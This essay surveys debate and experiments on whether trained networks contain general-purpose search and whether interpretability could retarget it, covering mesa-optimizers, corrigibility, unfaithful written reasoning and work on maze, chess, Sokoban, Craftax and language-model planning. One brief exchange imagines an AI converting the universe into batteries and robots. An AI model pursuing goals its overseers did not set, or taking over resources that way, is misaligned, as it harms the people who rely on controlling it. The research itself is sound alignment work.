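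Programmers like short programs because their own time is limited. Vendrov describes gradient descent as solving a different problem, which is to tune a computation to get the best result within fixed limits, such as 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Under a fixed budget, every operation used to compare options could have been used to run a better policy.

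Vendrov allowed for exceptions. Randomised mazes offer few shortcuts, so a network trained on them might well learn to search. Evolution favours designs with short descriptions because it has to encode them in a genome, but ordinary network training has no such constraint. The argument also covers only processes that evaluate many candidates. A thermostat just compares the temperature with a target and acts on the difference, and training could easily favour more elaborate systems of this kind.

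After reading Wentworth's post, Vendrov became substantially more inclined to expect inner optimizers resembling A*, despite the computation they require. Vendrov called general-purpose heuristic generators a strong reason to expect such optimizers, but thought recursion strengthened the case only for recurrent networks, which feed their own results back in, and not for transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

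Vendrov still rejected the compactness argument for current machine learning. Networks trained with a penalty on large parameters end up with small parameters, which isn't the same as a short description. If training really found short descriptions, people should be able to compress a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. According to Vendrov, in 2022 they could compress such models by about a factor of two before performance collapsed.

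Lucius Bushnaq replied that the two kinds of simplicity might be nearly equivalent, since broad basins go with few, small independent features. Bushnaq also doubted the compression test, because a network's parameters can vary freely in many directions even when no single parameter can be deleted. This objection weakens Vendrov's evidence but doesn't support the premise, since nobody in the exchange showed that a search process has fewer or smaller features than a set of heuristics that does the same job.

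### Where the plans come from

Rohin Shah thought that search would explain only a small part of how a model finds good plans. A model that can run 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then the result depends mostly on how it came up with those. If only one plan in 10^100 is good enough, finding it takes about 332 bits of information. Choosing the best of a million plans supplies about 20 of those bits, so the process that generated the million has to supply the other 312.

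Wentworth asked whether Shah was equating search with brute force, and brought up A* and relaxation. Shah knew about A*, but thought its heuristics were very specific to the setting and the goal. He asked why training wouldn't fill a network that only ever has one goal with heuristics for that goal alone. Wentworth said he was imagining a search process that makes heuristics as it goes and calls itself on new subproblems. Shah hadn't been thinking about recursion. He accepted that a learned program could plausibly work this way, and that the efficiency objection doesn't clearly apply to it. But he still expected real systems to be closely tuned to the domains they trained on, with search in a minor role.

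Another commenter made the case with Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with heuristics for judging whether a position is winning. Suppose you wanted Stockfish to have as many pawns as possible at move 40 instead. (The commenter's example was the largest number of pawns it ever has, which is trivial because nobody can gain a pawn.) The search would carry over, but the heuristics for winning wouldn't, and the engine's table of solved endgames would be useless. This counts against Wentworth's suggestion that stored solutions to common subproblems would speed up search for many goals. The commenter added that good heuristics tend to *multiply* speed, so a fully general algorithm may not be competitive.

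Wentworth mostly accepted that training rewards specialised heuristics. But he said that specialised systems won't be generally intelligent, and that generally intelligent systems will pose most of the risk. The Stockfish commenter replied that general systems are also better at some goals than others. People can pursue almost anything in principle, but they are far better at pursuing status than at making large cubes of iron. An AI with an unusual goal might lose to its rivals as badly as older machine-learning methods lost to modern ones. Another commenter expected less competition, so that pursuing a goal inefficiently could still be good enough.

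Fairy-Stockfish, a variant of the chess engine Stockfish, gives some support to both sides. *Playing strength*, a page on the project's wiki, reports that the program usually plays at master level under rules it has never encountered, with no adaptation. With an evaluation network trained for the particular game, it is superhuman in all the major regional variants, including Xiangqi and Shogi. So the general machinery plays well by itself, but specialised learning makes it much stronger. New rules change the environment, though, which on Wentworth's account should damage the heuristics more than a new goal would, so this isn't a clean test of changing the goal.

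### One pass through a transformer

*Searching for Search* raises a problem with the transformer architecture. Information passes through a transformer's layers once for each token (word or piece of a word) it produces, so the number of layers limits the number of serial steps per token. The layers also don't share weights, so if a search needs the same evaluation function at three different depths, the network has to learn it three times. A program can call one compact subroutine repeatedly, but a transformer can't do this within a single pass, which puts the recursion premise in tension with the compactness premise.

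Transformers can search within a single pass, though not in the way A* does. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained small transformers to find connections in graphs, networks of points joined by links. The trained models computed which points were reachable from every point at once. Each layer enlarged these sets, so the reach could grow exponentially with the number of layers. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a transformer with k layers (three or more) can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 129 steps for ten layers. However, transformers may not learn a search that they can represent. In the 2024 experiments, models had more trouble learning on larger graphs, and neither adding parameters nor writing out the steps solved this.

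### Search in written reasoning

The architectural objection is much weaker than it was in 2022, because language models now often write out long reasoning before they answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next pass through the same weights, so the number of serial steps grows with the length of the text, and the model can reuse a learned procedure as often as needed. A transformer that reads its own output is in effect recurrent, and Vendrov accepted the recursion argument for recurrent models.

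A transformer can compute far more when it writes out intermediate steps. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results limit a transformer without such steps to problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. With unlimited steps, it can simulate any Turing machine, so in principle it can run any program.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models rely on the text they write while reasoning. The researchers trained small transformers to multiply long sequences of elements from a mathematical group with 60 members, writing down the running product at each step. The models solved every length tested, up to 128 elements, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the running products. On the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the written reasoning lowered open models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points.

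Some of this written work can be search. Ma and Sojoudi studied depth-first search, which follows one path until it gets stuck, then backs up and tries another. They proved that a two-layer transformer can carry it out in writing, and that training can teach it to do so on graphs it has never seen. The prompt specifies the destination, so this is a learned, retargetable search for one narrow family of goals. But the training examples were depth-first searches, so the result shows that training can teach search by example, whereas Wentworth argues that training for good results will favour it.

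Text that looks like a search may also not be what finds the answer. Searchformer, a model described in *Beyond A\** (2024), learned to write out a run of A\* before its route, and did better than most models trained on routes alone. Valmeekam and colleagues trained similar models on 30-by-30 mazes, but trained one of them with A\* runs from other mazes. The model trained only on routes solved 10.0% of new mazes, the one with matching runs solved 79.9%, and the one with mismatched runs solved 83.3%, although none of the runs it wrote was valid for its maze. Those runs might still carry useful information in a form that the checker doesn't recognise. As He and colleagues note, the text can help a model reach the answer without being faithful or readable.

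In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the question using four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. They extracted every move that 14 models considered in their reasoning, across 9,696 turns, and tested which of those moves explained the final choice. The models often wrote out several moves ahead, but a formula that scored only the position after the model's own next move predicted its choices better than one that used the whole tree of extracted moves. When the formulas disagreed and one was right, the next-move formula was right 1,236 times and the whole-tree formula 512 times.

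The search did affect play, though. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, considered more moves and won more games when the researchers let it reason for longer. The improvement seemed to come from considering more alternatives rather than looking further ahead. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found a similar pattern in small models, whose written searches grew wider but hardly any deeper during reinforcement learning (training by reward). The models in both experiments are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may look further ahead.

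The search also doesn't have to be in words. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model that reasons by repeatedly updating its hidden state, and decoded which multiple-choice answer it favoured at each step. In 32% of cases it favoured one answer and then moved away from it, usually towards the right one. This is search in Vendrov's sense, since the model weighs several candidates, but choosing among four or five given answers is a much narrower task than returning a plan for an arbitrary goal.

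### Following instructions is not enough

A model that reasons in text, taken as a whole system, meets Wentworth's definition of general-purpose search. It takes in problems from a very broad range and returns plans, and the definition applies whether the work happens in the text, in the weights or in both.

That makes the definition easy to satisfy. Oliver Sourbut complained that it seems to admit matrix inversion, which finds the best-fitting line through any set of data points without considering alternatives. Someone else thought it would admit lookup tables. Wentworth answered that the definition excludes methods specific to a small number of problems, but what it excludes then depends heavily on how broad a "fairly broad range" is. Sourbut preferred to reserve the word "search" for processes that propose options and weigh them, even if the first proposal is usually good enough to accept.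 A model that writes out several moves and picks one would also count, if the weighing actually determines its choice.

Meeting either definition does not show that a network contains a separate search process. A model might use an instruction to select among a very large number of learned habits, with the goal influencing every layer and every sentence, and have no single part that takes in a goal and outputs a plan. Success on unfamiliar problems is good evidence against pure memorisation, but general heuristics can also handle such problems. Finding a search module requires looking inside the network for a part that takes a goal as input, then changing only that input and checking whether a competent plan for the new goal results. Researchers have tried to find such parts in networks that play chess, run mazes and solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

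## Retargeting the search: the proposal, the objections and the experiments

If a trained network contains a part that takes in a goal, people could change what the network pursues by overwriting that input. Wentworth proposed this in August 2022 in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a few days before the essay on general-purpose search. He had noticed that people would present a complicated alignment scheme and then add that it would work much better with great tools for interpretability, which is working out what a network's internal activity represents. He argued that with tools that good, you could skip the scheme and set the AI's goal directly.

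### Find the concept, find the search, connect them

The proposal depends on two assumptions. The first is that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so that the AI ends up with its own concept of something people would want it to pursue. That concept could be human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (roughly, cooperating with people who want to correct the AI or shut it down). The second is that training produces a retargetable search process inside the AI.

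Given both, you find the AI's concept of the desired target and its search process, then write the concept into the search's goal input. In the small maze from A1 to D1, you would find where a network stores D1 as its destination and write A3 there instead. The network would then search for a path to A3 without retraining.

Wentworth expected retargeting to be messier in practice. Finding the concept would probably be more like composing a description in the AI's internal language, and some targets would be easier to express than others. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier than "human values". He also expected to have to retarget repeatedly during training, while the search was only partly formed, to avoid ending up with a capable AI that already had the wrong goal.

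If all this worked, inner alignment would stop being a problem, because people would set the goal themselves instead of hoping that training had produced the right one. Outer alignment would remain a problem, because somebody would still have to choose the target. Wentworth didn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a nearly right target could be disastrous. But he also wanted the AI to be competent enough that its target would survive changes in how it understands the world. The method therefore suits AIs between these two levels of capability, and nobody knows how wide that range is.

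Wentworth thought that if one of the assumptions failed, this would probably damage many rival schemes too, and that an AI without retargetable search might not be very dangerous. Rohin Shah disagreed about the rival schemes. He argued that even crude interpretability tools would help with debate, in which two AIs argue against each other. For example, a debater who could show only which of its opponent's neurons were active might still reveal that the opponent was thinking about making pathogens. Shah argued that such crude tools wouldn't help with retargeting, because partly locating a search process doesn't make it possible to partly replace its goal. Wentworth agreed that this was one of the main points at issue, along with whether the systems that matter will search at all.

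One commenter thought partial success would still be useful, because tools that could read a search's target but not change it would let people stop a training run that was going wrong, perhaps long before it finished, then adjust it and start again.

### Having a search and being one

Partway through the discussion under the post, it emerged that Shah and Wentworth had been picturing different machines. Shah described both.

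In the first machine, search is a routine that the rest of the system calls. Another part of the system works out a useful subgoal, turns it into a well-defined problem with suitable heuristics, passes it to the routine and acts on the answer. The second machine is itself a search, with a model of the world, a set of high-level actions and one fixed goal. At each moment it plans towards that goal and carries out the first step of the plan.

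The proposal has a problem with both machines. If search is only a routine, the part that needs aligning is whatever chooses the subgoals, so it isn't clear what retargeting the routine would achieve. If the whole system is one search with one goal, its heuristics may be useless for any other goal.

Wentworth said he was imagining roughly the machine with a search routine. This surprised Shah because a routine that accepts any goal isn't itself a mesa-optimizer, and he had assumed the other machine throughout. He asked whether the plan was to remove the part that sets the goals and replace it with a fixed concept of human values. He also asked why, if the AI would still work after that, training hadn't already done the same thing with a fixed concept of reward.

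Wentworth answered that much of the goal-setting happens inside the search. The process calls itself on subproblems, and people should change only the "outermost call". In the small maze, overwriting the goal of every call with A3 would break the method, since the search could no longer aim for an intermediate square. If only the first call's goal is overwritten, the search can still choose intermediate squares that help it reach A3.

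Shah conceded that he saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on a program like this. He still expected more problems to appear once someone filled in the details, such as where the program keeps its concepts, and he still doubted that real systems would rely on search this much.

Nobody directly answered his question about reward. One possible reply is that training might well determine the outermost goal, but retargeting would then overwrite it. The harder case is a system in which many learned habits set the outermost goal from moment to moment. Replacing them with one fixed target would also remove their other functions, such as detecting when a plan no longer makes sense.

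Shah had also asked whether one could retarget an adult human, given perfect tools for reading and editing the brain. He expected not. Wentworth expected that one could, because people already take on all sorts of arbitrary jobs, although the result would be single-minded and quite unlike a normal person. But he added that most people spend most of their time acting "out of cache" and hardly use their search process. This seems to undercut his claim that retargeting completely eliminates inner alignment. If an AI also acts mostly from stored habits, changing the goal of its search leaves those habits in place, and some of them may serve the old goal. (Even the search might pursue its new goal slowly, as the Stockfish example suggested.)

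Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of brain-like AI, pointed out that the idea doesn't require a *learned* search. If programmers build a planner into the system themselves, they know where it is, and they can look through the system's world model and mark things as good or bad by hand. That removes the assumption Shah doubted most, but it is still difficult to decide which concepts to mark and how strongly. The early part of training is also dangerous, because the AI hasn't yet learned the concepts that people want it to pursue.

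### Saying what the target is

A network learns its concepts only as precisely as its training requires. The maze agent that trained on red doors never needed to distinguish doors from red things. If someone found a concept that is active whenever the agent sees a door and pointed the search at it, this would work until the agent learned that not all doors are red and not all red things are doors. Its target could then become either doors or red things. An AI's concept of human values could be vague in the same way, and could become precise in many more ways. Retargeting throughout training might help, so that the AI refines the concept while pursuing it. But then people need an accurate specification of the target to train on, which is what they had hoped to get from the AI.

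Wentworth discusses a related difficulty, the pointers problem, in *The Plan* (2023), a statement of his research strategy. Someone who plants a tree wants the actual tree to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. But "the tree" is a variable in that person's model of the world, and nobody has a general method for connecting such variables to the things they represent. Aiming a search at a variable inside an AI raises the same difficulty.

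By then, retargeting the search had become the last step of what Wentworth called his median plan. He thought the main obstacle was understanding abstraction. In his view, researchers pick a convenient unit, such as a single neuron, find that it mixes several meanings, and conclude that networks are hopelessly messy, when they have only chosen the wrong unit. He hoped for a theorem specifying which structures in a trained system correspond to which structures in the world. If training reliably produces general-purpose search, such a theorem would remove the main obstacle to retargeting. If it doesn't, there would be no search to retarget, but Wentworth expected the theorem to be valuable for interpretability anyway.

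Wentworth's 2025 update to *The Plan*, posted on 31 December, has the same last step. Its standard example of a natural abstraction is the energy of a gas. Collisions between molecules quickly wipe out almost all other information about their motion, so any observer, human or not, should end up using energy to make predictions. A commenter objected that "love" and "humour" aren't like this, because they depend on how human minds work, and an AI with a different kind of mind may have no reason to form these concepts. The objection seems right, but it counts more against aiming a search directly at human values than against aiming it at something like the user's intention. Wentworth described the question of how networks represent the structure of their environment as wide open.

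In January 2025 he and his collaborator David Lorell had suggested a different kind of target, instrumental goals, in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*. Someone whose only goal is to bake one cake doesn't care if the oven melts ten minutes afterwards. But going out for cocoa powder is an instrumental goal, meaning that it serves another goal, and it comes with unstated limits, such as not smashing the eggs on the way to the shop. A restaurant chef has more of these limits, because the other chefs need clean plates and need to be able to find the eggs.

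Wentworth and Lorell proposed an AI that has only instrumental goals of this kind, with no terminal goal. A mind that breaks problems into subproblems has to handle instrumental goals anyway, so it could treat the top-level problem in the same way as the subproblems. They hoped such an AI would be corrigible, since it would try not to interfere with other agents' goals and would keep its own behaviour predictable.

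A commenter replied that the chefs cooperate because they all work for the same restaurant, and that an AI without that shared purpose might convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots, which are useful for almost anything. Wentworth answered that it would do so only where this didn't interfere with subgoals that serve a wide variety of other final goals. His answer depends on whether one set of limits protects nearly everyone's goals, and he acknowledged having only a hand-wavy picture of those limits.

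### Moving a target inside a network

In a full demonstration of retargeting, researchers would give a network's planning process a goal that training never rewarded, and the process would produce competent plans for that goal. Researchers have achieved parts of this in experiments.

In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained on mazes with cheese near the top-right corner. They found eleven channels (grids of numbers inside the network, laid out like the maze) that tracked the cheese. By raising the activity at another square in these channels, they could sometimes draw the agent there, though less reliably for squares far from its usual route to the corner. The agent therefore kept some of its ability to navigate when they moved the target outside the region where the cheese had been in training. But they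 changed only the target's location, and they didn't show that the network planned its route.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) came closer to finding a plan. The researchers ran the neural network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without the engine's usual search. In positions with a single best line of play, a simple decoder could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activity on the squares of those future moves also had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose. The network was looking ahead, but always in order to win, and the researchers didn't try to give it another goal.

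### A planner in Sokoban

Researchers know most about networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues found plans inside a network that had learned from reward alone, without a built-in planner. They decoded the plans, watched them form, and checked that the plans influenced the network's moves.

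Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism. Suppose a box has to go down two squares and right two squares to reach its target. One channel is active at the squares where the box will move down, and another where it will move right. The network builds the path forwards from the box and backwards from the target, adding squares at each step. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked path and erases it, so another path can replace it.

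When two routes are equally good, both appear at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections responsible for this suppression in one level, both routes stayed active.

They also tested whether the network uses these channels. Of its 96 channels, 59 carry plans. Wiping what those 59 had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also wiped a random 37 of the plan channels, which lowered it by 41.3%. When they edited the channels for box movements, they could change the network's action 86.3% of the time.

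The researchers used their understanding of the mechanism to get the network to solve a larger level. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, where paths are short. They multiplied the strength of the path-extending connections by 1.4, which stabilised longer paths, and the network solved a 40-by-40 level.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The network proposes several paths, compares them and keeps one, which satisfies even the narrower meaning of "search" that Oliver Sourbut preferred. Whether it explicitly represents an objective is less clear. Training penalized it 0.1 points for every step, but the activity in the plan channels doesn't reflect the length of a path. The network tends to choose short paths because they connect first. Its preference for short paths is therefore a side effect of how the search runs, and there is no stored preference to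 edit.

Every new level retargets this planner in a small sense, because the network sees the target squares and the same connections build a path to wherever they are. Taufeeque and colleagues also got it to take the longer of two paths. Neither change alters the overall goal of getting boxes onto targets. That goal seems to be spread through the connections that start paths at boxes and targets, so a network that had to keep boxes *off* the targets would probably need different connections. Sokoban is also a poor place to try retargeting because the game offers few other goals. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) describes retargeting there as infeasible.

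### Reflexes in a larger game

That project started from Wentworth's proposal and used Craftax, a game with more goals. Craftax is two-dimensional and similar to Minecraft, and its players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps.

The first attempt looked for a stored goal. Decoders could predict what the agent would collect or make next from its internal activity, but decoders given only the game screen's contents did about as well. Pushing the activity towards a different goal didn't change what the agent pursued. There was no sign of a goal input or of long-range planning.

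The second attempt worked much better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further, rewarding each for only one thing, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water. The researcher then took the parameters that had changed most and transplanted them into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 parameters, at most 1% of the total, were enough to make the original agent as good at the new task as the specially trained copy. Transplanting two sets at once mostly produced an agent that pursued both goals.

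Here the goals did change and the agent stayed competent. But each transplant came from a copy that had already trained on the new goal, so the method couldn't set a goal without that training. The agent had also learned to do most of these things in ordinary play. The write-up's interpretation is that the transplants strengthened existing reflexes, such as habits useful for finding coal. Evidently a collection of heuristics can also be steered towards different goals, so changing an agent's behaviour doesn't show that it contains a search.

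*Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* proposes a test that would avoid the first problem. A small agent was trained alternately to pick up blue keys and purple keys, and did well at whichever it had practised last. The plan was to find the part of the agent that stores the target colour and edit it, without further training, so that the agent collected yellow keys instead. Nobody had tried the edit when the write-up appeared in August 2024.

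### Plans in language models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model had "rabbit" and "habit" active as possible endings before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", although this didn't rhyme.

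This changed the model's target and left its competence intact, since the model composed a new line to reach the new word. But the word was a subgoal, and the model's larger task was still to complete a poem. In Wentworth's terms, the researchers changed one of the inner calls, if the model has calls at all.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks for longer plans in a language model that moves through a grid to a goal. The researchers trained a decoder on 3,000 journeys to predict ten actions from the model's internal activity. They applied the decoder before the model began to reason in writing and after it had finished, to compare how much of the plan was present at each point.

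A decoder can find activity that accompanies a plan without causing it. In the Sokoban network, using a decoder to edit the agent's movements changed the action only 20.7% of the time, while editing the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues identified changed it 53.2% of the time. To test whether a language model's plan can be retargeted, someone would have to write a new destination into the model's internal activity and see whether it finds a good route there.
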